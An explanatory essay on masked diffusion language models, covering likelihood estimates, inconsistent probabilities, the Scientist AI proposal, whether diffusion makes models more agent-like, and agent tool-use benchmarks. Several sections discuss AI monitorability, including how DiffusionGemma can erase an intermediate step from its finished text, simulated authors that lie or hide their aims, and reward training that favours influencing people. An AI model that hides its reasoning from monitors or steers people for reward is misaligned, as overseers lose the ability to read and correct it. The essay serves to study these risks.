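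*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains that the bound lets researchers compare masked diffusion with autoregressive models on perplexity. Programs estimate the bound from a sample of random maskings, often 128. If they mask tokens as in training, some maskings hide no tokens, which wastes a pass, and a masking at a very low level can receive a very large weight. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* avoids both problems by choosing how many tokens to hide, always at least one.

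Opinions differ on how good the bound is. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) describes it as tight and a practical substitute for the exact value. Turok and colleagues call it loose and add that it describes a sampler that large models rarely use, since most of them choose positions by a fixed rule. With such a rule, a given text can arise in only one order, so the average over orders reduces to a single term. Their method, DUEL, finds that term by replaying generation:

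1. The program masks the whole text.
2. The network runs, and the rule selects one or more positions.
3. The program writes the true tokens there and adds the logarithms of their probabilities to the total.
4. The cycle repeats until no masks remain.

Turok and colleagues used both methods to score LLaDA-8B on six multiple-choice tests with long answer options. Average accuracy was 54.3 percent with the bound, 56.8 percent with the exact likelihood in confidence order, and 58.5 percent with the exact likelihood in left-to-right order. On a law-school reading test, accuracy rose from 55.4 to 65.1 percent.

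The exact likelihood was still a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Probabilities computed directly from the scores were so overconfident that Turok and colleagues had to rescale them for each task. Even then, the model scored only 0.597 with the bound and 0.644 with the better exact method on a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where chance is 0.5.

DUEL doesn't work for samplers that choose positions at random or remask tokens, because many sequences of steps can then produce the same text. Its distribution also changes with the rule for choosing positions, so the probability a masked model gives a text depends on the sampler.

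### Predicting from the prompt alone

A forecast has to come from the prompt, but most of a masked model's training examples show words on both sides of a blank. *Conditional Inference Mismatch in Structured Diffusion Language Models*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, studies this mismatch. Predicting from the prompt alone means averaging over all the text that might follow:

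$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{later text}} P(\text{later text} \mid \text{prompt})\; P(\text{yes} \mid \text{prompt, later text}).$$

In the rain example, the sentence about getting soaked follows with probability 0.074. "Yes" has a probability of 0.81 if that sentence follows and 0.26 if it doesn't, so its average probability is 0.074 × 0.81 + 0.926 × 0.26 = 0.30. For a real text, the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length.

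A perfect network would return 0.30 directly when everything after the prompt is masked, but ordinary masking rarely produces that pattern. With a 20-token text, the chance of hiding exactly the last ten tokens is

$$\int_0^1 t^{10}(1-t)^{10}\,dt = \frac{1}{21\binom{20}{10}},$$

or about 1 in 3.9 million. The network has to generalise from other patterns, most of which are easier because later words reduce uncertainty. In the example, knowing whether the sentence about getting soaked follows lowers the average entropy of the answer from 0.88 to 0.82 bits. The workshop paper calls this difference the entropy gap.

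Predictions also get worse as more of the text is hidden. When Amador Díaz López hid 15 percent of a text, BERT recovered 61.0 percent of the missing tokens, but with 60 percent hidden it recovered only 24.4 percent. Part of this drop is unavoidable, since the model has less information to predict from.

The workshop paper describes repeated denoising as an approximate way to do the averaging, because the model draws later text and then conditions on it. If the program draws "We got soaked on the way home" first, the next pass gives "yes" a probability of 0.81. Over many runs, a perfect model's answers would average 0.30, but no single run would show that figure. The paper finds that this procedure can amplify uncertainty when the model conditions on its own generated later text. For a one-token forecast, reading the probability on the first pass is therefore safer, provided the network has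 learned to predict from prompts alone.

Masking later positions more often during training gives the network more practice at predicting endings from intact beginnings. This partially reduced the entropy gap in the workshop paper. *Objective-Induced Conditional Mismatch in Sequence Diffusion Models*, a companion paper, also reports better predictions from context in controlled experiments.

In *Reducing Pretraining-Generation Mismatch in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) pick a boundary in each training text, leave everything before it intact and mask only tokens after it. They also train the network to predict the first part from left to right. This improved reasoning and coding in several model families. But when they masked more and more of the prompt in a separate test, the method lost its advantage and eventually did worse than ordinary diffusion training. The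 method may therefore improve predictions from an intact prompt but weaken the model's ability to fill blanks anywhere, which is diffusion's main advantage for such queries.

### Multiplying in two orders

Suppose a forecast has two blanks, and someone wants the probability that they contain "heavy rain". The program can reveal either word first. A network might give these results:

| Revealed first | First probability | Second probability | Product |
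|---|---|---|---|
| "heavy" | 0.20 | 0.60 for "rain" after "heavy" | 0.120 |
| "rain" | 0.30 | 0.25 for "heavy" before "rain" | 0.075 |

Both products are supposed to be the probability of "heavy rain", so an exact model would give the same value for each. If the other three figures are right, the 0.25 should be 0.4. But the network computes the two second-step figures from different inputs, and no term in its training loss compares them.

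Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain the problem by counting the probabilities each model supplies. If a text has two positions and the vocabulary has two words, there are four possible texts, and three numbers determine all their probabilities. A left-to-right model supplies three, one for the first word and one for the second word after each possible first word. A masked model supplies six, two when both positions are blank and four when only one is. These six are learned separately, so they agree only if training happens to make them agree, and the number of extra probabilities grows quickly with longer texts and larger vocabularies.

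*Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (Yao, 2026) measured the disagreement in a modern diffusion model by using the smaller version of LLaDA2.1 to score the same 128-token continuations of 1,000 web texts in several orders. The average log-probability per token was −3.00 from left to right and −3.49 in the least favourable order, or perplexities of about 20 and 33. Over 128 tokens, a difference of 0.49 per token changes the probability of the text by a factor of about $10^{27}$.

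This is an extreme case, because the least favourable order always revealed the true token to which the model gave the lowest probability, which requires knowing the text in advance. Revealing the most likely true token first gave almost the same score as going left to right. Yao also found that confidence-based samplers fill in content words in nearly left-to-right order, so scores may differ much less between the orders that programs actually use. But the test only rearranged tokens within blocks of 32, and shuffling the whole text might produce larger differences.

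Older models that fill in blanks have the same weakness. Young and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on groups of four phrases such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". Eight conditional probabilities connect the words in each group, and any seven of them determine the eighth. The eighth probability from the larger RoBERTa typically differed from the value implied by the other seven by a factor of about 2.2.

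The disagreement can change answers as well as probabilities. When Young and colleagues had UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, answer MMLU questions with two mask patterns, its answers differed 14 percent of the time on average. Using the answer from whichever pattern gave the highest probability often improved accuracy, which suggests that the model draws on partly different knowledge under each pattern.

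### Consistent text, inconsistent answers

Left-to-right models avoid disagreement between orders because they use only one. Young and colleagues point out that this is true even of an untrained network. Its random weights define a single consistent distribution over texts, but its probabilities are useless as forecasts.

Left-to-right models can still contradict themselves across different prompts. *CONTESTS* (Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend, 2024) tested 18 models by multiplying the probabilities of two neighbouring words in both orders. Seven were masked models, and the other 11 generated text one token at a time and were prompted with instructions to fill in the blanks. All 18 systematically favoured one order on Wikipedia text, and 16 did so on news articles published after their training data ended. The bias was stronger in the 11 prompted models, but their prompts differed between the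 two orders, so their results don't contradict the counting argument.

The test detects only a consistent bias toward one order, so a model with large errors in both directions could pass it. The masked models' errors did vary widely around an average near zero, though larger masked models were more consistent.

Rephrasing a question can also produce inconsistent probabilities. A model might give "yes" a probability of 0.3 after "Will it rain tomorrow?" and 0.6 after "Will it stay dry tomorrow?". The two should add up to 1, since exactly one of these things will happen. But the prompts are different texts, and a distribution over texts can assign any probabilities to the words that follow each one. An earlier study that Wagner and colleagues review found that models are sensitive to the order of the options in multiple-choice questions. A masked diffusion model can give inconsistent probabilities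 across prompts as well as across different orders of filling in the text.

### The Scientist AI proposal

In both kinds of model, the 0.3 for "yes" is the predicted probability that a text would say "yes", and a writer may have reasons to write "yes" other than expecting rain. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a model trained on human text learns to imitate people with goals of their own, and that the prompt determines which sort of person it imitates. The paper proposes a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, with a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

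Bengio and colleagues developed the idea further in 2026. Before training, a program would rewrite every source as a set of statements and label each by kind. Most ordinary sources would count as claims, recorded with their author and date, as in "A forecaster wrote on Tuesday that it would rain on Wednesday". The program would reserve plain factual form, as in "It rained on Wednesday", for direct measurements, completed computations, proven results, and hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. The Predictor then learns the probability that a statement is true, given this evidence. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, which is developing the system, contrasts this with language models, which initially learn which words come next.

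A user would ask about rain in the factual form. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio explains that this should reveal the system's own estimate instead of what a person would say. The factual form should also help with the evidence test. If the system had earlier output a random "yes", the record would contain only the fact that it had output "yes". A Predictor that correctly treated that answer as random would leave the probability of rain at 0.3.

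The design also handles intermediate reasoning differently. A language model that writes "A storm front is coming" bases its next words on that sentence. In the Scientist AI, a component called the Explainer proposes such statements, and the Predictor estimates whether they are true. Suppose a front has a probability of 0.4, and rain has a probability of 0.6 with a front and 0.1 without one. Averaging gives

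$$0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.30,$$

whereas a model that simply accepted its own sentence about the front would say 0.6.

Neither autoregressive nor diffusion models meet this requirement, because their training data doesn't separate claims from facts. A rumour and a rain-gauge reading are both text to predict. Bengio and colleagues specify what a program that separates claims from facts must achieve, but they don't provide a finished method.

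The Predictor's answers must also be consistent with each other, and its training is meant to remove contradictions, such as probabilities for rain and no rain that don't add up to 1. The usual losses for language models compare each prediction only with the training text, not with the model's answers to related questions.

Finally, training must not reward answers for their effects on the world. Ordinary training on a fixed collection of text nearly meets this condition, but later training on human ratings does not, because it rewards replies for pleasing the raters.

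A masked model might still suit part of the Predictor's job, because it can predict any token from any visible ones, much as the Predictor has to estimate any statement from any set of others. But it would need a way to prevent the disagreements that Yao and Young and colleagues measured. Even a consistent Predictor could be wrong, since Bengio and colleagues promise only an approximation to the best estimate from its data and starting assumptions.

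## Does generating by diffusion make a language model less of an agent?

Generating by diffusion doesn't in itself make a language model less of an agent. If two models produce the same texts with the same probabilities, the authors they imitate say and do the same things, regardless of the order in which each model fills in the words. How much a model behaves like an agent depends more on whose writing the prompt calls for and whether training rewards the model for the effects of what it writes.

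### Running an author

An agent is a system that chooses its actions for the sake of their results. A network trained only to predict text isn't obviously an agent, since it will continue a recipe or a ransom note equally well. But the author of a ransom note has a plan, and to continue the note well the network has to predict what that author would do next. Each time the program samples more words and feeds them back to the network, it carries the plan a step further. If the words go into an email or a computer's command line, the plan has real effects, whether or not the network has goals of its own.

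Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022) calls the network a simulator and the characters in its text "simulacra". The simulator is like the laws of physics, and the simulacra are like the things that obey those laws. The laws of physics have no goals, even though they govern animals that do. According to the essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis", a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of its own ability.

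Hubinger and colleagues consider careful use of such predictors the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work out of language models. The prompt has to be chosen carefully because later observations in it can change what the model infers about earlier events. For example, if the prompt includes a report of buried treasure being found in Toronto tomorrow, the model can infer that the treasure was probably there yesterday. They most stress the danger that the most likely author of a text may be another AI. Someone who asks for a brilliant research paper dated 2040 might get an imitation of whatever AI the model expects to be writing papers by then, possibly one that hides its aims.

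None of this depends on writing from left to right. Conjecture uses "simulator" for any model trained to predict its data, whatever its architecture.

### Same texts, same author

Suppose a left-to-right model and a diffusion model both produce each text x with probability p(x). Let f(x) be 1 if the author lies somewhere in x, and 0 otherwise. The chance of a lie is then

$$P(\text{lie}) = \sum_x p(x)\, f(x),$$

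which contains nothing about how the program drew the text. If the author lies in 3 percent of the first model's texts, the author lies in 3 percent of the second model's texts too. The same holds for threats, requests for passwords and anything else that a reader could find in the finished text.

It also holds in conversation. Write $u_k$ for the user's messages, $m_k$ for the model's replies and $h_k$ for everything said before message k. A conversation has the probability

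$$\prod_k P(u_k \mid h_k)\; p(m_k \mid h_k, u_k).$$

The first factor depends on the user, who sees only the text, so it is the same for both models. If the two models draw their replies from the same distribution, the second factor is also the same, and each conversation has the same probability with either model. This also holds if the "user" is a computer that runs the model's commands.

A perfect masked diffusion model produces the same distribution over texts whatever order it fills in the tokens, so it would simulate a scheming author exactly as often as a perfect left-to-right model would. However, this argument doesn't cover drafts or internal computation, and no two real models have exactly the same distribution.

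### What differs in practice

DiffusionGemma allows a fairly direct comparison, because the same weights can generate text both ways. On AIME 2026, a set of competition maths problems, Google DeepMind reports scores of 69.1 percent by diffusion and 84.2 percent from left to right. On the easier GSM8K problems, the scores are 96.3 and 96.6 percent. An author who is good at maths will therefore be less competent when the program uses diffusion, but these errors have no particular tendency to make a scheming author honest or remove its goals.

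A second difference is how much the model can work out before it produces a readable intermediate result. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) measures this as "opaque serial depth", the longest chain of computation between two readable points. A left-to-right model reaches a readable point with every token. If none of DiffusionGemma's intermediate states count as readable, its longest chain over 48 steps is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the autoregressive model it came from. A typical run has only 12 to 16 steps, which cuts the chain to about a third of that length.

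The states are mostly readable. When Engels and colleagues restricted the prediction feedback at each position to tokens with a probability above 0.03, the model did as well as before on maths, science and coding benchmarks. Even on the first steps, more than 85 percent of these tokens matched or resembled the final token at that position or a nearby one. If people can read these states, DiffusionGemma's longest opaque chain is only 1.1 times as long as Gemma 4's.

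Engels and colleagues also tested how well a monitor could identify, from each model's output, what had influenced that model's behaviour, and found little difference between the two models. They note that these outputs covered many canvases, and that DiffusionGemma reasons from left to right between canvases. The result is therefore weaker evidence about what might stay hidden within a single canvas.

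In one experiment, part of the model's working did disappear from the finished text. DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In successful runs it often wrote the 3 first, used it to compute the next terms, and then overwrote it with "Gold". A left-to-right model can't erase a step this way, although anyone who saves DiffusionGemma's drafts can still find the 3.

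The third difference is that later text can shape earlier text. Google DeepMind asked both models to solve 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², giving the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 wrote −1, reached −25 in its reasoning and added a correction. DiffusionGemma's leading answer changed from −1 to −15 to −25 as it generated the reasoning, and the reader saw only −25.

Engels and colleagues found something similar when they asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800. The model's leading answer was 9 at first, but changed to 8 after the model filled in the reasoning below it. (The count is 9 if it includes 400.) In other cases the model locked in a wrong answer before it had worked out the reasoning.

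DiffusionGemma settles some features of a reply very early. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, it predicted after a single step that the text would end by about position 55, while most of the words were still undecided. The finished reply had 50 tokens. When writing code, it often settled the main logic before the variables and comments that appear above that logic.

### Does writing everything at once favour planning?

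These examples look like planning, which would make a simulated author more effective. The best evidence that diffusion helps comes from puzzles that are easy to solve backwards. For example, if five corridors lead from an entrance and only one reaches the exit, someone at the entrance has to look all the way down each corridor before taking the first step, while someone walking back from the exit never has to choose between corridors.

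Trainin, Abend and Ravfogel (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, found that non-autoregressive models learn to use this asymmetry, and so learn such tasks more efficiently than autoregressive ones. The advantage comes from avoiding the difficult search, so it should be smaller for goals that people can reach in many ways, such as winning an election, because the route back from the goal then branches too.

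*Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026) calls next-token prediction "inherently myopic" and uses diffusion to generate a vector that serves as a plan before a left-to-right model generates the text. In one experiment, the left-to-right model received either a vector computed from the true continuation or random noise. Compared with noise, the true vector mainly raised the probability of words that carried the meaning. This shows that the model can follow a good plan, but it doesn't measure how well diffusion plans, because the plan was computed from the true continuation.

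Left-to-right models can also learn to look ahead. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) trains a model to pause before certain tokens and feed its internal state back into itself for several steps, predicting one more upcoming token at each step. This model did substantially better than both autoregressive and non-autoregressive baselines on mazes, Sudoku and ProsQA, a set of logic questions. Conjecture points out that even ordinary next-token training rewards some foresight, because predicting the next move of someone with a plan requires some idea of the plan.

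Diffusion also needs suitable training. DiffusionGemma could revise a whole Sudoku grid at once, but Google DeepMind found that it solved none of the test puzzles until it had trained on Sudoku. After training, it solved 84.4 percent of them, in about 11 steps instead of 41.

Writers on AI safety forums disagree about whether diffusion models would stay safe as they become more capable. *Generative, Episodic Objectives for Safe AI*, a forum post, argues that current AI training has features that would keep even a superhuman system safe. One is the generative objective, which trains a model only to produce things like its training data. The post lists diffusion models and GPT-3 as examples. Others have raised a concern in forum discussion of diffusion planners for robots. A diffusion model learns to make all parts of a plan fit together, so a very strong one might choose early steps for their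 distant consequences and pursue a wrongly learned goal in situations unlike its training. The reply was that a text diffusion model still learns only to match its training texts, one short text at a time.

The length of the canvas limits this concern for current models. In DiffusionGemma, later words can influence earlier ones only within 256 tokens, so the model has to write a ten-page plan one canvas at a time, moving forward as a left-to-right model does. The puzzle results also measure skill at reaching a goal that someone else supplied, so being very good at Sudoku doesn't show that a model wants anything.

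### Mistaking a choice for inside knowledge

Imitating an expert can also make a model a worse agent. In the prize-or-frog game, a model that copies an infallible expert becomes certain of winning as soon as it has picked a box at random. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem remains if the expert sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the expert picks the right box 90 percent of the time. If the model draws box 1 and treats this as the expert's choice, it calculates

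$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{box 1 chosen}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9.$$

If it treats the choice as an intervention, the probability stays at the correct value of 0.5.

Ortega and colleagues don't discuss diffusion, but their argument can be extended to it. The extension here is not theirs. Say a masked diffusion model has learned from records of the form "The player opened box [ ]. The prize was in box [ ]." A perfect model gives the four possible records these probabilities:

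| | Prize in box 1 | Prize in box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player opened box 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Player opened box 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the program fills in the choice first, it draws each box half the time, and the model then puts the prize in the chosen box with probability 0.9. If the program fills in the location first, the model makes up a location and then picks the matching box with probability 0.9. Either way, 90 percent of the finished records show a win. But a program that opened the chosen box in a real game would find the prize half the time.

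The second order is stranger, because the model chooses a box to match an outcome it made up. A left-to-right model couldn't do this with these records, because it has to write the choice first. A uniform-state model such as DiffusionGemma could adjust both blanks until they matched. On average, the made-up location does no extra harm here, because the model still opens each box half the time.

Avoiding self-conditioning doesn't remove the error. If a user writes "The player opened box 1. The prize was in box [ ]", a model queried once gives box 1 a probability of 0.9, even though the prompt contains none of the model's own output. That probability is right if the sentence describes the expert but wrong if the user picked the box at random, and the model can't distinguish the two cases unless the text specifies which applies.

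Diffusion also makes it easy to write the ending first, which can cause another mistake. Suppose a mountain pass is open on 20 percent of days. Drivers who know its condition take the pass when it is open and arrive early. On other days they take the valley road and arrive on time. Someone writes "We arrived early" at the end of a diffusion model's canvas and asks it to fill in the route. In the records, everyone who arrived early took the pass, so the model writes "the pass" every time. A driver who follows this advice will find the pass closed on 80 percent of days.

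Ortega and colleagues warn about this in general terms. Choosing a goal is an action, so conditioning on success gives the model false information about the hidden facts, in this case the state of the pass. The same error can occur in left-to-right models if the desired result comes at the start of the text, as it does in some systems for controlling robots and playing games.

### Expecting to play badly later

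*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem related to self-delusion called "predictor-policy incoherence", in which a model chooses its first move as if someone less competent would make the rest.

Their example is a game of three rounds, in which a player picks a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time whatever comes next. Any other sequence loses. The model learns from players who pick at random, and then has to play as the winners did. Three diamonds come up in one game out of eight, and games that start with a heart and win make up a quarter of all games. Among winning games, the share that start with a diamond is therefore

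$$\frac{1/8}{1/8 + 1/4} = \frac13.$$

The model starts with a heart two times out of three, although a diamond would be better. After a diamond it would play perfectly, because every winner who started with a diamond picked two more diamonds. But its first choice reflects how often random players go wrong after a diamond, without accounting for how well the model itself would play.

Diffusion makes no difference here because the equal-distribution argument applies. If the program writes "won" at the end and has a perfect diffusion model fill in the cards, three diamonds come up one time in three, whichever card it fills in first. Larger models and more data of the same kind wouldn't help either, since the prediction is already correct for the random players.

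As a remedy, Douglas and colleagues propose training the model on its own games. If it plays many games and learns only from those it wins, each round of training doubles the odds that it starts with a diamond, because it now wins every game that starts that way and half of the others. The probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, and the model's chance of winning rises from 2/3 to 3/4, 5/6 and 9/10. They prove that repeating this training converges to the best possible strategy, provided the original model gave every move some chance.

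They also tested whether training a model on its own games reduces self-delusion. Small left-to-right models learned to open a padlock with 15 switches from the games of experts who knew the whole code. Ten settings were always the same and five changed at random, so the models could learn only the ten fixed ones. They still predicted that the lock would open once they had moved the last switches, as it always had for the experts. Training on their own attempts, including the failures, cut a measure of this false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18. Their success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent, because the training improved their predictions about whether the lock would open but couldn't reveal the five random settings.

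Two rounds of such training raised the model's average tic-tac-toe score against a random opponent from 0.71 to 0.83 when the model moved first, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. But the measured incoherence did not fall steadily, and the theory guarantees only that it vanishes in the limit.

Training a model on its own actions thus corrects its mistakes by making it a better agent. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes prefer to keep the mistakes to limit what powerful models can do.

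### What the training rewards

A diffusion model that learns only by restoring real texts has no incentive to steer events. Suppose that 70 percent of the training texts about bakeries like the one on Mill Street contain "Yes", and that explanations are easier to predict when they follow "No". Favouring "No" wouldn't make the model's task easier, because the text already exists and the words that come next don't change. It would only make the prediction worse, raising the average loss from 0.61 when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 to 3.23 when it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.01.

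Next-token training has the same property. Conjecture notes that GPT never generates continuous text during training, so nothing evaluates the consequences of its output. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, another forum post, adds that a model trained only on existing text predicts worse if it allows for the effects of its own predictions, so training discourages it from doing so. Prediction feedback doesn't change this, because its training loss includes a stop-gradient.

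Nor is training on its own output enough to create an incentive. If a program draws many texts from a model and trains the model on all of them, the expected change is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_x p_\theta(x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The change comes from selection, such as keeping only the games that the model won. Reinforcement learning selects by giving each finished text x a reward R(x) and making the choices that led to high rewards more likely. In its simplest form, for a diffusion model that takes T steps, the direction of the update is

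$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x) \sum_{k=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(s_k \mid s_{k-1})\right],$$

where $s_k$ is the draft after step k. Every step gets credit for the final reward. A token that appears in the third draft and is gone by the fourth becomes more likely if texts that passed through it tend to score well. The 3 that turned into "Gold" is the kind of step that such training could reinforce. Over several canvases, the first can also earn credit for what it leads the model to write in the last.

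DiffusionGemma's training includes both kinds. In the first stage, the model learns to restore real text from noise. In the second, according to Google DeepMind, it generates its own series of drafts and is trained to earn higher rewards and finish in fewer steps, on tasks covering helpfulness, maths, coding and following instructions. This stage raised the average score on two hard benchmarks by 10 points and increased the output from 5 to nearly 20 tokens per pass. Replies also became almost half as long, which Google DeepMind calls an emergent effect.

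Most of this is steering only in a mild sense, because the model learns to guide its own reasoning towards a correct answer. If the reward depended on people's reactions or the results of commands, training would also favour influencing those. The same is true of left-to-right models, which developers routinely train with such rewards. Even after its first stage of training, DiffusionGemma already had a history of reinforcement learning, because it started from the finished weights of Gemma 4, which had been trained that way.

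The second stage also makes the network's predictions more certain, because certain predictions let it stop sooner. A probability read from the finished model may therefore be a weaker guide to the evidence than one read before this stage. Engels and colleagues warn that extensive training on outcomes could make the states between steps harder to read, in which case their reassuring results might not hold for later models.

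It is unclear how much of a predictor's character survives such training. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* argues that a predictor favours likely outcomes over extreme ones. If the prompt calls for a lot of paperclips, for example, the most likely continuation is that someone buys them from a shop. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, also a forum post, argues that agents built from such models may keep their safety advantages after further training on their own attempts. The card game suggests that there is a limit to how much survives. The untrained model played much as typical winners had, but each round of selection moved it closer to the strategy that wins most, and after enough rounds it would no longer play much like a typical player.

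A weaker kind of selection can happen without any rewards. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes a model that finds a good way to explain a formula. People repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, the next model trains on those pages, and training reinforces whatever produced the explanation. The post argues that models will pull the world towards their predictions more strongly as this loop gets faster and carries more information. The loop runs through readers and the web, so it works the same way for any kind of model. Diffusion could speed it up, since DiffusionGemma writes nearly five times as fast as Gemma 4 on the same chip.

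## Do diffusion models behave differently over many turns and tool calls?

The first diffusion models tested as agents repeated failed actions and garbled their tool calls far more often than left-to-right models. Much of this difference seems to come from training, since the two kinds score about the same after the same agent training. Neither kind can take back an action, so over many turns a diffusion model depends on its own past output much as a left-to-right model does.

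### The loop outside the model

A program turns a language model into an agent by running it in a loop:

1. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far.
2. The model writes a message, which usually contains some reasoning and a tool call. A tool call is a command for another program, such as a web search or an order form.
3. The program carries out the command.
4. The program adds the message and the result to the model's context, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

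This loop runs forwards however the model writes each message, because an action must happen before its result. Suppose an agent that uses a diffusion model orders a cake from a bakery. While the model is writing the order, it can still change "Monday" to "Tuesday". After the program sends the order, the program could blank "Monday" in the transcript and let the model fill in another day, but the bakery would still bake the cake for Monday. To change the day, the agent has to send a correction, as a left-to-right agent would.

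A diffusion model also has to stop at each tool call, even if the block it is refining has room for more text, because anything after the call would be a guess about a result that doesn't exist yet. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Decoding*, point out that programs compute this extra text and then discard it. They trained a small controller that shortens the block when the message needs less space and fills in predictable formatting all at once. Their method used 20.6 percent less computation on average than the most efficient alternative they tested.

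The same boundary has to hold during training. If a search and its results fall in one block, the network can see the results while it learns to write the search, though in use it never has them at that point. *DLLM-Searcher* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore hides the results from the network in such cases.

A diffusion model can write the parts of a message in any order, and *DLLM-Searcher* uses this to send a search before the model has written its reasoning. The program places the markers for a tool call in the block in advance and adds 0.5 to the network's confidence at every position between them, so the sampler fills those positions first. The search then runs while the model writes its reasoning, which cut running time by 13 to 22 percent with almost no loss of accuracy. Left-to-right Qwen3 models lost noticeably more accuracy when prompted to write the tool call first. However,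 only the diffusion model had been trained to use this order, on its own runs.

If the model writes the search query first, it also can't correct a mistake in the query that it notices while reasoning, because the query has already gone to the search engine.

### The first broad test

*The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared four diffusion models with two left-to-right models of similar size. The models did household tasks, ran science experiments and moved around a grid in three simulated worlds, with up to 30 actions per task. A separate benchmark, BFCL, tested tool calls. The table gives success rates in percent.

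| Model | Simulated worlds, average | Single-turn tool calls ("live" set) | Multi-turn tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-8B (left to right) | 45.0 | 78.0 | 12.5 |
| Ministral-8B (left to right) | 31.8 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
| LLaDA-8B (diffusion) | 7.5 | 11.6 | 0 |
| Dream-7B (diffusion) | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Fast-dLLM v2, 7B (diffusion) | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| dLLM-Var, 8B (diffusion) | 2.0 | 34.1 | 0 |

In the simulated worlds, the diffusion models often fell into retry loops, repeating one action at least three times in a row. Their tool calls failed mostly because the JSON was broken or values were missing or wrong. Automatic repairs helped little, and 86 percent of outputs still failed when three kinds of repair were combined. Advice from a left-to-right model raised one diffusion agent's success rate only from 0.7 to 2.2 percent.

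Lu and colleagues blame parallel generation, arguing that it makes later decisions depend less on earlier ones. Their experiment can't establish this, because the models also differ in training. Dream-7B, for example, started from the weights of Qwen2.5, which is older than the Qwen3 model in the comparison. They also found diffusion models useful for other jobs within an agent, such as summarising its memory and selecting tools.

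### Why failed actions come back

In *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, Qiu, Mower and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific cause for the retry loops. Choosing what to do after a failure is hard, so a confidence-based sampler leaves that choice until late. By then, the failed action is already in the context, where the model can copy it.

One study examined 208 points in household tasks where LLaDA-8B was repeating an action. It tested whether LLaDA preferred the repeated action or a sensible alternative, then made the same comparison with ten random tasks in place of the original. If a model chooses actions to suit the task, a new task should often change its preference. LLaDA's preference changed in 6.6 percent of comparisons, and on average it favoured the repeated action whatever the task. For Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model, the figure was 44.4 percent. Qwen had picked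 the alternatives to suit the original tasks, which probably widened the gap.

This test supports only part of the explanation. It scored complete actions with randomly placed masks and did not use the confidence-based sampler, so LLaDA's network favours the repeated action even without that sampler. Changing the sampler might therefore not be enough to prevent retry loops.

Qiu and colleagues describe the bias as an extra weight on actions that stand out in the history. If u is the task, s the history and a an action, the model's probability is

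$$\pi(a \mid s, u) \;\propto\; \mu(a \mid s, u)\; e^{\varepsilon(s, a)},$$

where μ is the probability without the bias and ε is the extra weight, which doesn't depend on the task. This suggests a remedy, which is to ask how well each action explains the task.

Suppose an agent looking for a pen has just found a drawer locked. Without the bias, it would try the drawer again with probability 0.2 and go to the desk with probability 0.8 (all numbers here are invented). If its task were to open the drawer, the probabilities would be 0.6 and 0.4. If the bias multiplies the weight on trying the drawer again by 12, the probability of doing so rises to 0.75 in the pen task and 0.95 in the drawer task, so the agent usually goes back to the drawer in both cases.

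Reversing the question gives a better choice. If the two tasks are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{pen} \mid \text{desk}) = \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.05} = 0.83, \qquad P(\text{pen} \mid \text{drawer}) = \frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.95} = 0.44.$$

Going to the desk is much better evidence that the agent is looking for a pen, so it gets a higher reversed score. A masked diffusion model can estimate this score by masking parts of the task description and predicting them from the history and the proposed action.

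The method reduced retries in all 16 settings that Qiu and colleagues tested. LLaDA improved most on household tasks, where its success rate rose from 8.7 to 16.2 percent. That is still far below the 76.1 percent that Qwen-8B achieved in Lu and colleagues' test of household tasks, so the loops explain only part of the weakness. The theory assumes that the network's forward and reverse probabilities agree, but real masked models often give inconsistent probabilities when they fill blanks in different orders.

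### What agent training changes

Training on examples of tool use removes many of the early failures. Before such training, the diffusion model behind *DLLM-Searcher* failed on its first turn for all 500 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents. It wrote nothing 156 times and left out the tool call 142 times, and most of the other failures were formatting errors. *DLLM-Searcher* then trained the model on 3,977 records of successful searches by a stronger model, and afterward on pairs of its own right and wrong attempts. The trained model averaged 56.6 percent accuracy on four question sets, compared with 56.5 percent for R1-Searcher, a left-to-right search agent.

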